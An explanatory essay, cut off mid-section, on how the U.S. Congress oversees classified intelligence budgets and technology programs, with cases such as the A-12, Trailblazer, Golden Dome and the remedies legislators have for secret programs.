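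William Richardson, a taxpayer, tried to get details of CIA spending through the courts. The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money, and Richardson argued that the 1949 law allowing the CIA to keep its spending secret violated this clause. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not sue, because the secrecy harmed him no more than it harmed every other taxpayer. The Court did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the fact that no one could sue supported the argument that the subject was "committed to the surveillance of Congress, and ultimately to the political process."

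This remedy is weak because voters would have to punish their representatives for spending they cannot see. It did eventually lead to the 2007 law, but that law covers only the total.

### Bad figures and lost money

The Navy developed the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers, as a special access program (SAP). In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was going well. Within weeks its two contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, admitted that they were behind schedule and would exceed their price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. A Navy inquiry later found that the program's managers had been too optimistic and that warnings about costs had not reached Cheney. He cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

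Congress could have cut the A-12's budget at any time, but it was relying on information that had misled even the secretary of defense. Secrecy reduced the number of people who could have contradicted the program's managers, but it was not the only cause of the overrun, because public weapons programs also exceed their budgets.

In 1994 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds the country's spy satellites, was building a headquarters in Virginia. That August, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that nobody had told them the building's full cost, about $310 million. A review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress, but it criticized the agency for not listing the building separately in its budget. The agency had also been accumulating unspent money that Congress had voted for satellites. Press estimates of this reserve rose from more than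 $1 billion in September 1995 to nearly $4 billion the following spring. In February 1996 the CIA's director and the secretary of defense removed the agency's two top officials.

The agency's budget documents made it hard to ask even what an office building cost or how much money was left in an account, and the problem persists. In its bill for fiscal 2027, the House Intelligence Committee calls the amount of intelligence money missing from agencies' budget explanations "significant", according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements every year since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean audit.

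### Two attempts to end a program

In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to stop development of a spy satellite that other countries would find hard to detect. The Washington Post reported that the satellite's projected cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The committee had voted to end the program two years in a row, but the House and the Senate's appropriators had kept it funded. That December Senator Rockefeller and three other Democrats refused to sign the final agreement on the intelligence bill. Rockefeller told the Senate that the bill included a wasteful and unjustified program, which he could not name. Congress passed the bill anyway. The director of national intelligence reportedly cancelled the satellite in 2007.

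The senators on the committee knew about this program and had made up their minds, but they controlled only one of the votes they needed. Because the program was secret, Rockefeller could not look for allies outside Congress or even tell his colleagues in open debate what he opposed.

Congress had more success with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The program was public, and after an outcry over privacy, Congress ended its funding in September 2003. But the law still allowed funding for some foreign intelligence tools, with the details left to a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that parts of the program had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names.

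The agencies had not defied Congress by continuing this work, because the same law allowed it. Voters saw their representatives end an unpopular program, while a few committees knew which parts would survive. The public ban did close the Pentagon office and forbid the wider project, but voters could not find out how much of the research had stopped.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States, is a current test of Congress's budget power. Its existence and purpose are public, but the Pentagon has classified most of the design. Congress first funded it in July 2025. News reports put the sum at $23 billion to nearly $25 billion, perhaps because they count different items. The law provided the money only in broad categories, such as $7.2 billion for "space-based sensors", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not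 clear on Golden Dome's attributes*.

By December, lawmakers from both parties said they had not received the detailed spending plan they had ordered. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee said its members "have zero on the cost". Senator Angus King, the senior minority member of the subcommittee that oversees missile defense, wanted to know what technology the Pentagon would deploy, what it would cost and which parts of the country it would protect.

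Some of the disagreement was partisan. Deb Fischer, the Republican who chaired King's subcommittee, said she was comfortable with the information she had. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said members were starting to get a better idea of the system. But Republicans also held the majority on the defense panels that repeatedly complained in their reports about knowing too little.

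In January 2026 appropriators from both houses wrote that "insufficient budgetary information" had left them unable to oversee the program's plans effectively, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They still gave it about $13.4 billion. In return they required the Pentagon to provide:

- a spending plan within 60 days, with measures of cost, schedule and performance, tied to a final design;
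- a plan for testing the system in flight, on the ground and against cyberattack;
- quarterly updates on spending and progress;
- a separate volume of budget documents every year from fiscal 2028.

The separate volume may be the most useful of these, because Golden Dome has no clear boundary in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) reported that the documents published with the 2026 spending bill rarely mention the program by name, and suggested that the Pentagon was using the label for missile defense work it had already planned. But Congress had also demanded budget data in the 2025 law, and Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say* reported that, according to the appropriators, the administration had not delivered it. The administration then received another $13.4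 billion, so officials had little reason to fear the consequences of ignoring the next order.

The public cost estimates don't help legislators much either, because none is an independent estimate of the system they are funding. In March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, put its cost at $185 billion, up from $175 billion, and expected completion by 2035 instead of 2028. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budgets for Congress, published an estimate of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures describe different systems over different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that the Pentagon is hiding a trillion dollars. CBO priced a notional shield that would meet the requirements in President Trump's executive order. "We did not estimate the cost of [the DOD] system at all," CBO's David Mosher told senators on September 29, according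 to MeriTalk. He added that a smaller system could cost less.

### Money outside the annual budget

Congress approved the 2025 payment through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, rather than through the annual appropriations bills. That choice changes who has to act if a program goes wrong.

Suppose a program costs $10 billion over five years and legislators lose confidence in it after two years. If Congress provides $2 billion a year, either house can block the remaining $6 billion by declining to approve it. If Congress provides all $10 billion at the start, both houses have to pass a law to take back what is left, and they need two-thirds of each house to override a veto by the president.

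For fiscal 2027, the administration wanted nearly all of Golden Dome's money to come through reconciliation again, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). It wanted to fund government-owned AI infrastructure the same way. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation gives it more flexibility to make large one-time investments. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and provided only the small sum the administration had requested in annual appropriations. Senate appropriators published their own bill on November 16, 2026.

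| Golden Dome money | Annual appropriations | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 law | – | $23–25 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 spending bill | $13.4 billion | – |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $0.4 billion | $17.1 billion |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 | $0.4 billion | – |
| Senate committee's bill, fiscal 2027 | $9.4 billion | – |

The Senate bill would cut about $8 billion from the president's total request for Golden Dome. But it would provide more than 20 times the annual funding he had asked for, so the program's managers would have to return to the appropriators for more of their funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary by its Republican majority, says that moving money into the annual budget makes funding more stable and predictable. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee also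 thought relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success. The bill was only a proposal. *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the government was running on temporary funding until December 11 and that the committee had not announced a date to debate the bill.

Appropriators have a selfish reason to dislike reconciliation, because it takes decisions away from their committees, but it also seems to leave them less informed. After the administration moved two nuclear missile programs to reconciliation, a senior Republican Senate aide called their funding a "mystery", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 31*.

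Needing Congress's votes may also make officials more willing to talk. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss Golden Dome. *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the program's general was warning in public that the shield would not exist unless Congress made its funding a priority. But he was asking for money, and seven weeks later King was still complaining that the public did not know what the system would protect.

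### A program that did not exist

Budget oversight also depends on secret programs actually existing. On October 6, 2026, David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to wire fraud after inventing classified programs to obtain government money. The Justice Department put the total loss at about $194 million, according to KJZZ's *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026).

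Rush told contractors that secret government work required the payments, and he used his real authority to approve them. He had one contractor send about $145 million to a holding company and used the money to buy four luxury homes in Florida, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme*. To get gold, he said he was working on a Top Secret project that had to deliver valuables to people he could not name. A contractor wired $45 million for this in January, and in May FBI agents found about 300 gold bars in his home. Rush had also tried to get another $100 million released from a government contract.

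Unnamed people familiar with the investigation told the Washington Post that Rush had set up his fake program as a SAP, according to *CIA officer accused of stealing gold*, the Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review. They said he had formally admitted two colleagues to the program, which kept them from discussing it with anyone else, and had persuaded one of them to transfer millions of dollars. It was unclear whether the colleagues knew the program was a sham. These details are less certain than the ones Rush admitted in court, but they would help explain why nobody stopped him sooner, since a colleague with doubts could not have checked them with anyone outside the program. A former senior intelligence official told the Post that agencies often disguise payments so that foreign spies cannot trace them, and that the agencies then cannot trace them either.

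The CIA caught Rush itself. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said an internal investigation had found the evidence and that the agency had immediately referred the case to the FBI. Officials briefed the intelligence committees. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, asked, "From an oversight standpoint, how the hell did this happen?" There is no public sign that either committee had noticed the missing money before then.

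Congress would have had trouble finding this fraud through the budget. The loss was less than 0.2 percent of one year's intelligence spending. The committees' lists of approved special access programs would not have helped unless someone had told the committees about Rush's program. An auditor inside the CIA who compared payments with those lists would have had a better chance.

In July, before Rush pleaded guilty, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that cited his case as evidence of waste, fraud and abuse in classified budgets. The bill would forbid intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees and put more pressure on agencies that have not received a clean audit. It would also give law enforcement powers to the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies, Christopher Fox, who had argued that lacking them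 inhibited oversight. The Senate committee's version would require agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution.

The ban on concealment would probably not have stopped Rush, because he was deceiving his own agency as well as Congress. Better audits might have stopped him if the auditors had been able to see the most secret accounts and ask what the contractor's $45 million had bought.

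## Do the overseers understand the technology, and have they reason to learn it?

Most of the legislators who oversee secret technology are not experts in it. They depend on small staffs and have few outsiders to ask. At the latest public counts, the two intelligence committees together had about 77 staff to oversee 18 agencies, which spend more than $100 billion a year on satellites, interception, covert operations and analysis. The members could learn more than they do, but voters give them little credit for it.

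### Seventy-seven people

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) lists 35 staff at the House Intelligence Committee, and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin) lists 42 at its Senate counterpart in 2022. Both counts come from telephone directories, which can miss people or list some who have left, and neither count separates investigators from clerks. The House number rose from 24 in 2015 to 42 in 2019, then fell again. For comparison, the House Agriculture Committee had 40 staff in 2023.

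The House committee authorizes both the national and the military intelligence budgets. Its Senate counterpart authorizes only the national one. In fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for military intelligence, or $106.3 billion in all. That gives:

- House: $106.3 billion ÷ 35 = about $3.0 billion per staff member
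- Senate: $76.5 billion ÷ 42 = about $1.8 billion per staff member

Other committees have even fewer staff for the money they oversee, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. The Congressional Research Service put intelligence at about 11 percent of the defense budget in 2018. On that basis, the House Armed Services Committee, which had 56 staff in 2023, oversees roughly nine times as much money as the intelligence committee with 1.6 times as many people.

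The Armed Services Committee gets more outside help than the House Intelligence Committee. Many defense programs are public, so auditors, reporters and losing bidders do some of the Armed Services Committee's work for it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2025 that his committee "can rarely turn to those resources". He was supporting a request for $19.2 million over two years, of which the committee planned to spend $9.5 million in 2025. Congress gave the national intelligence agencies $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The committee's planned spending for 2025 was therefore a little over one cent for every $100 the agencies received, and part of it had to pay for a secure computer network and vault-like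 offices.

There seems to be no public list of the staff's qualifications, so outsiders cannot tell how many are engineers. Himes said the committee needed people with the technical backgrounds that private companies compete for. Rick Crawford, its chairman, told the same hearing that a security clearance alone was not enough and that a new employee could take several years to become expert in the programs the committee oversees, so he was recruiting people who had worked inside them. This is probably the fastest way to get staff who know which questions to ask, but it risks hiring overseers who share the assumptions of the people they oversee, a risk also seen with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

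Members have less time to learn than their staff do. As of 2018, House rules generally limited a member to eight years on the intelligence committee, to keep members from growing too close to the agencies. A representative who needs three years to understand a satellite program has five left to use that knowledge, and a big satellite can take more than five years to build. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit in 2004, so Dianne Feinstein, who joined its committee in 2001, could serve until her death in 2023, long enough to see several programs go from proposal to launch or cancellation.

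Members' own offices can give them little help with this work. Each representative can generally have two aides with security clearances, out of an average office of 15. Those aides are not allowed access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that protects much of what intelligence agencies collect and how they collect it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Senators also get two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, and their party leaders can waive the limit. Since 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee's rules have also provided money for one committee aide to represent each member. The House Intelligence Committee had no equivalent when the Congressional Research Service compared the two in 2018.

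### Borrowed expertise

Congress once had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. It opened in 1974 and, by the time it closed, had about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. When a committee requested a study, the office assembled a panel of scientists, companies and other interested groups to advise its analysts. The analysts then described what the technology could do and what options Congress had, usually without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised the office.

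Some analysts at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had clearances, and the office's work on missile defense shows why that was useful. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter, who had seen classified material on the subject, concluded that the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it. In 1988, after a lengthy security review, the office published a longer study, which warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically when first used in a war.

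Members of Congress who doubted the Pentagon's claims thus had a public document by someone who had read the secret ones. A committee aide could not easily have supplied that, because the public would have had no reason to trust an aide over a general. But studies like these also persuaded some Republicans that the office leaned toward the Democrats. Others complained that it took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. After Republicans won both chambers, they closed the office in September 1995 to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. The House also cut its committee staff that year from 1,947 to 1,258, according to Petersen.

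The office's value was limited because it worked only on request and could not assess a program that nobody had asked about. The A-12 stealth aircraft program failed while the office existed. Still, if it had remained open, it could have examined the kinds of proposals that went wrong in the decade after it closed, before Congress committed billions of dollars to them.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken over part of the role. It began technology assessments in 2002 and in 2019 set up a science and technology team, which has grown to more than 100 people. But the auditors' access to intelligence is doubtful. In 2010 Congress reaffirmed their authority to examine intelligence agencies. The next year the director of national intelligence promised in a directive to cooperate, except on "intelligence capabilities and activities". That exception covers most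 of what a committee needs to know to find out whether a secret system works.

In the late 1990s, the Senate Intelligence Committee found another source of technical expertise in its Technical Advisory Group, made up of cleared scientists and executives who volunteered their time. The group studied the NSA in 1998 and correctly warned that it was falling behind as the world's communications moved from radio and telephone lines to digital networks and optical fiber. The committee pressed the agency to modernize, but the agency's attempt was a disaster. An unpaid panel can tell senators that an agency has a serious problem, but it is much less suited to monitoring the agency's solution month by month.

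### Trailblazer

Trailblazer was the NSA's plan to find useful messages in the growing volume of digital traffic. Michael Hayden, who became the agency's director in 1999, wanted large companies to build it because he thought the NSA's own engineers had become insular. In 2002 the agency gave the main contract, worth $280 million, to a group led by Science Applications International Corporation. Hayden told senators in 2005 that the program was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and well behind schedule. The agency abandoned it soon afterwards and, according to press reports, had spent more than $1 billion on it.

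At least one overseer foresaw the trouble. Diane Roark, a Republican on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, handled the NSA's account from 1997 to 2002 and knew the agency's technical people well. She doubted that Trailblazer had a workable design. She favored ThinThread, a far cheaper system that a few NSA employees had already built, and helped get it funded. In April 2000, after some of those employees had talked to congressional overseers, Hayden complained in a message to the agency's workforce that individuals had contradicted a position the agency had settled on, and wrote that he could not tolerate it.

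Roark left the committee in 2002. That September she and three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste in Trailblazer. His report of December 2004 largely supported them, finding that the NSA was spending money inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital traffic available to it. In 2007 the FBI searched Roark's home while looking for the source of the Stellar Wind leak, but prosecutors never charged her. A heavily censored version of the inspector general's report became public in 2011.

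So Congress had the expertise in this case, in one well-informed aide, and the NSA had it too, among the engineers its director had overruled. Roark lacked the power to make anyone act on it. She could brief members, but most of them had no way to choose between an aide and a decorated general who said his critics did not understand the scale of the problem. Hayden maintained that ThinThread could not have handled the volume of traffic, and since the agency never deployed it in full, nobody can be sure he was wrong. More engineers on the committee's staff might have helped mainly by making Roark harder to dismiss as one person with a favorite project.

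Congress eventually acted in 2003, a year into the main Trailblazer contract. It took away the NSA's power to approve major purchases for its modernization program and gave that power to the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer.

### Future Imagery Architecture

The National Reconnaissance Office chose Boeing in September 1999 to build its next generation of spy satellites, some with cameras and some with radar. The program, Future Imagery Architecture, was supposed to provide more frequent pictures from smaller, cheaper spacecraft. In a 2007 history of the program for The New York Times, Philip Taubman called it perhaps the most spectacular and expensive failure in 50 years of American spy satellites and put the loss at $4 billion or more.

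The committees knew about this program and had approved its budget, and the agency had publicly announced that Boeing had won the contract. The House Intelligence Committee had even helped shape the idea by pushing for smaller satellites in the mid-1990s. But Boeing had never built a camera satellite of this kind, while the losing bidder, Lockheed Martin, had decades of experience. Boeing also kept sending Washington reassuring reports after key parts of its design had begun to look unworkable.

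An overseer who understood satellites could have asked in 1999 why a newcomer expected to do something harder than its rival had done, and for less money. Asking this required some knowledge of the industry but no access to the design. But finding the faulty parts that later delayed the work was the agency's job, and no committee could have been expected to do it.

The agency's own experts did only somewhat better than Congress. In 2002 Peter Teets, its new director, appointed a panel to find out what was wrong. According to Taubman, the panel reported that the satellites were far behind schedule and would probably cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than planned, then advised him to continue and ask for another $700 million. A Pentagon advisory group under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, concluded in 2003 that the program as originally contracted was underfunded and technically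 flawed, and that the government had lost much of its ability to manage space projects. John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, finally ended Boeing's work on the camera satellites in September 2005. Work on the radar satellites continued, and the first reached orbit in 2010.

In these two programs, knowing more would have helped Congress most at the start, when it could still compare a proposal with the alternatives. After the contractors started work, even the best-informed people found reasons to continue.

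### Patrols and alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered a well-known explanation for why legislators seem to neglect oversight. They distinguished two kinds. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee looks for trouble by examining a sample of an agency's work through hearings, audits and visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency and to complain when it harms them, and legislators respond to the complaints.

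McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take up legislators' time and mostly find nothing that voters care about. An alarm takes little of their time until someone complains, and a member who then fixes the problem has a grateful constituent. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be overseeing its agencies quite well.

Secrecy disables most of the alarms. If a farm agency miscalculates a subsidy, thousands of farmers will notice when the check arrives, their association will hire a lawyer, and the local representative will hear about it within days. But if the NSA copies a farmer's messages by mistake, he will never know. A rival company that could explain why a secret satellite will not work may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. So intelligence overseers have to rely on patrols, which the theory predicts legislators will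 avoid.

Congress still hears about some problems from inside the intelligence agencies. Since 1989 the CIA has had a Senate-confirmed inspector general who must report serious problems to the intelligence committees. Congress gave several other intelligence agencies their own inspectors general in 2010. Employees can also go to the committees directly. Women at the CIA did so over the agency's handling of sexual assault complaints, and Congress responded in 2023 with new rules for reporting and investigating such cases. It seems significant that any legislator could understand what these women were reporting, while Roark's warning was about data processing.

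When a technology is public, legislators can hear from outside experts who disagree about it. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. One member worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to AP. The questions were broad, and Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. But the members could hear a think-tank president, a law professor and a former Pentagon official disagree. If the models under discussion had been secret, the executive branch would have decided who could take part.

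### What a member gains by learning

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has made the fullest case that the problem lies in Congress's incentives. In a 2010 article with Julie Quinn, and in her book *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she compared intelligence with other policy areas by how actively the committees held hearings and produced legislation, how many interest groups cared about the subject, and how long members stayed. Zegart found that members also lacked electoral rewards for overseeing intelligence, so better access to information alone would not solve the problem. Few organized groups in the field supply members with money, votes or expertise, and the benefits of intelligence are spread across the whole country instead of falling on one district.

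A member of the Agriculture Committee who masters crop insurance can hold a meeting about it with constituents. A member of the Intelligence Committee may spend as many hours studying radar satellites but can't discuss what he learns with voters. His knowledge also gives him limited power even on the committee, because the defense appropriators control the money. They have less reason to study the subject, since intelligence makes up only about a ninth of the budget they handle.

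Zegart's comparison counts public hearings and bills, but intelligence committees do much of their work in closed briefings and classified annexes, so the counts will miss some of it. This problem is hard to avoid with classified subjects, and it affects her findings on interest groups and time served less. Her argument does not require members to be lazy. When the House was about to give its intelligence committee a 31 percent budget increase, she welcomed it in The Intercept's *Congress to Get More Money to Scrutinize Government Surveillance and Spies* (2017): "Asking tough questions starts with great staff." A larger budget can pay for better staff, but it may not give members a reason to listen to them.

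Loch Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee before he became a scholar of intelligence, has described the pattern that results. Members patrol rather half-heartedly for years, until a scandal or an intelligence failure shocks them into activity. The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who makes the same argument and counts five such shocks:

- the abuses that the Church Committee investigated;
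- the Iran-Contra affair;
- the discovery that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was spying for Moscow;
- the September 11 attacks;
- the false reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Each was already public when energetic oversight began. Trailblazer and Future Imagery Architecture are not on the list, although together they wasted about $5 billion. A technical failure in a secret program does not usually attract enough public attention to prompt such oversight. Even if legislators catch up once something goes wrong, they are likely to learn only about the part that reached the newspapers.

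### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in its 2004 report. It had interviewed many members and staff of both parties and found widespread dissatisfaction. It blamed members' unfamiliarity with the subject, combined with the need for secrecy, and warned that tinkering with the existing structure would not be enough.

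The commission wanted to make oversight worth members' effort. It recommended a single joint committee or, failing that, a committee in each chamber with power over both authorization and appropriations, so that members who learned the subject would also control the money. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman, said that without budget power "you do not have sufficient clout to bring about transformation". The commission also recommended ending term limits for committee members.

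Congress accepted the parts that took little power from other committees. The Senate abolished the term limit and gave its committee more control over nominations. It also voted for a new appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, but the defense appropriators opposed it, and it was never created. In 2007 the House created a 13-member panel from its appropriations and intelligence committees to study intelligence spending. The panel could make recommendations but not write the bill, and the House abolished it in 2011. Since then a few appropriators have been able to sit in on the intelligence committee's meetings.

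This record supports Zegart's argument fairly well. Congress had a famous commission, a grieving public and nearly three years' warning of the problem, and it still would not move control of the money. But appropriators had their own arguments. Satellites that serve both spies and soldiers are hard to divide between two budgets, and two sets of committees may catch mistakes that one would miss.

### When oversight has helped

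Defenders of the committees can point to results. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had sometimes promoted reforms that many people agree improved the agencies. The Senate committee's effort to stop an overpriced stealth satellite in 2004 looks good in hindsight, since the executive branch later reached the same conclusion. The Technical Advisory Group saw the NSA's problem early, though people may disagree about the remedy.

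The Predator drone is perhaps the best technical example. In the late 1990s the Air Force's normal purchasing system was slow to develop it. Richard Whittle's history *Predator* (2014) describes how Representative Jerry Lewis and Michael Meermans, an Air Force veteran on the House Intelligence Committee's staff, used the intelligence bill to give the program to a small unit known for modifying aircraft quickly. That unit later helped to arm it. Meermans knew the unit and could judge what it was capable of, which is the kind of knowledge Crawford now hopes to hire. Lewis also had the sort of incentive that Zegart finds missing elsewhere, because the drone's manufacturer tested it in his district. (Whether arming it was a good thing is another matter.)

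The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025) makes a broader case from the committee's work in 2023 and 2024. Congress enacted the committee's authorization bills for both fiscal years. The bills changed how the intelligence agencies manage their most restricted programs, to improve congressional oversight, and set up an AI security center at the NSA. The committee also held at least 16 hearings and briefings on Russia alone.

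These are signs of a busy committee, which is better than the one that met once in 1951. But senators may leave a briefing on Russia knowing much more about the war in Ukraine without learning whether the satellite that took the pictures was worth its price. The report says that most of the committee's oversight happens in secret, which is a fair excuse, but a committee that had done very little could offer the same one.

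The useful cases suggest that overseers do best when the technical question is narrow and somebody on the committee already knows the field. In all of these cases, overseers pushed a program forward or questioned its price. It is much harder to find a case in which a committee understood a secret technology well enough to conclude on its own that it was dangerous.

### Party loyalty

A member may also understand a program but keep quiet because the president belongs to his party. The intelligence committees' rules are supposed to discourage this. On the Senate committee, the majority has only one more seat than the minority, and the minority's leader on the committee serves as vice chairman. The 2004 reforms gave the majority 60 percent of the Senate committee's staff money and the minority 40 percent. The House committee gives two-thirds of its resources to the majority and one-third to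 the minority.

Both committees investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, which provided a rough test of these arrangements. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. The House committee split into hostile camps that issued rival memos and reports. The Senate committee stayed mostly united and published a five-volume report that members of both parties supported. The Senate's rules may have helped, but the temperaments of the two chairmen probably mattered at least as much, and one comparison cannot separate the effects of rules and temperament.

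The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test of whether a lack of expertise is the main thing holding the committees back. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their vote, according to Curlee (2026), in *After Good Faith*. Vice President JD Vance also blamed the war for his party's loss. The committees will have new chairs, but the secrecy laws and most of the technology will be the same. If the number of hearings and subpoenas jumps within a few months, a lack of expertise cannot have been the main obstacle.

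However, a jump in hearings about Iran would be weak evidence that Congress oversees secret technology well. The war was public, voters punished the president's party for it, and Democrats have every reason to keep raising it. Time spent on programs that no candidate mentioned, such as an overdue satellite or a classified test of an AI model, would be better evidence. The hardest test will come when a Democratic chair learns that one of the next Democratic president's secret programs is failing.

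## What can legislators do when they object to something they may not disclose?

Legislators who object to a secret program have several remedies, but those a single member can use are weak or risky, and the stronger ones usually need a majority. In the best-documented recent case, two senators objected for years to the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records, but Congress ended the program only after Edward Snowden made it public.

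| Remedy | Who can use it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter | Any member who knows of the program | No public count |
| Blocking a nominee | One senator can delay; a majority can reject | No public count |
| Cutting funds | A majority of either house | Attempt on telephone records failed 205–217 in 2013 |
| Closed session | Two senators, or a majority of the House | Senate: more than 50 since 1929. House: four between 1830 and 2008 |
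| Formal vote to disclose | A committee majority, then the full chamber if the president objects | Two House committee votes in 2018; apparently no vote by a full chamber against a president's objection |
| Speech under constitutional immunity | Any member | Rare; Senator Gravel in 1971 is the main case |

Some of these remedies work better for getting information than for releasing it. In 2013, before the Senate confirmed John Brennan as CIA director, the intelligence committee obtained secret legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad with drones. The administration had long withheld them. Senators could then read the opinions, which were still not available to voters.

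A closed session lets members discuss a secret program with colleagues who know nothing about it. In November 2005 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, forced one over a delayed inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq. The Senate then set up a group of six members to speed up the inquiry. This was a modest success, but the subject of Reid's complaint was already public.

### Voting to disclose

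Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the Senate publish classified information against the president's wishes. The committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, then notifies the president and waits five days. If he objects personally and in writing, the committee may take the question to the full Senate. The Senate debates it in closed session and can approve the release, reject it or leave the decision to the committee.

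By August 2014 the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8, according to Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), which suggests the elaborate procedure may be one reason. Critics quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2013) blamed Congress's reluctance to challenge the agencies' claims about what must stay secret. Senators who object to a program are also often a minority on the committee, so they would lose the first vote.

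The House has a similar procedure in its Rule X. In January 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee used it to release a memo alleging that the FBI had misled the surveillance court about a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The FBI said publicly that it had grave concerns about facts the memo left out, but President Trump allowed its release. The committee then voted to publish the Democrats' reply, but Trump objected, and it came out later with passages removed. Of the two disclosures, the procedure worked more smoothly for the one that suited the president.

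### Gravel's reading

The Constitution says that members of Congress may not be "questioned in any other Place" about a speech or debate in either house. A senator therefore cannot be prosecuted for reading a secret aloud in the Senate.

Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska relied on this protection in June 1971, when the courts had temporarily stopped newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the history, had given him a copy through a reporter. On the night of June 29, Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read from the papers until he broke down in tears, and put thousands more pages into the record. The next day, the Supreme Court allowed the newspapers to resume publication.

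In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Court ruled 5–4 that the immunity covered what Gravel and his aide had done at the meeting, but not arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. The Senate never punished Gravel, and because he had received the papers from a leaker, he had no arrangement with an agency to lose. An intelligence committee member who did the same might never get another useful briefing.

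The immunity also does not protect a member from his own chamber, which can censure him, take away his committee seat, or, by a two-thirds vote, expel him. Before representatives can see classified information, they must swear not to disclose it without the House's authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators swear no such oath, but the Senate's ethics committee must investigate unauthorized disclosures from the Senate's intelligence committee.

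In 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll. The House ethics committee found the House's rules too ambiguous to justify punishing him, and the CIA later dismissed two officers over its work in Guatemala. His disclosure had an effect, but few members would want to rely on ambiguous rules to protect them from punishment.

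### The telephone records program

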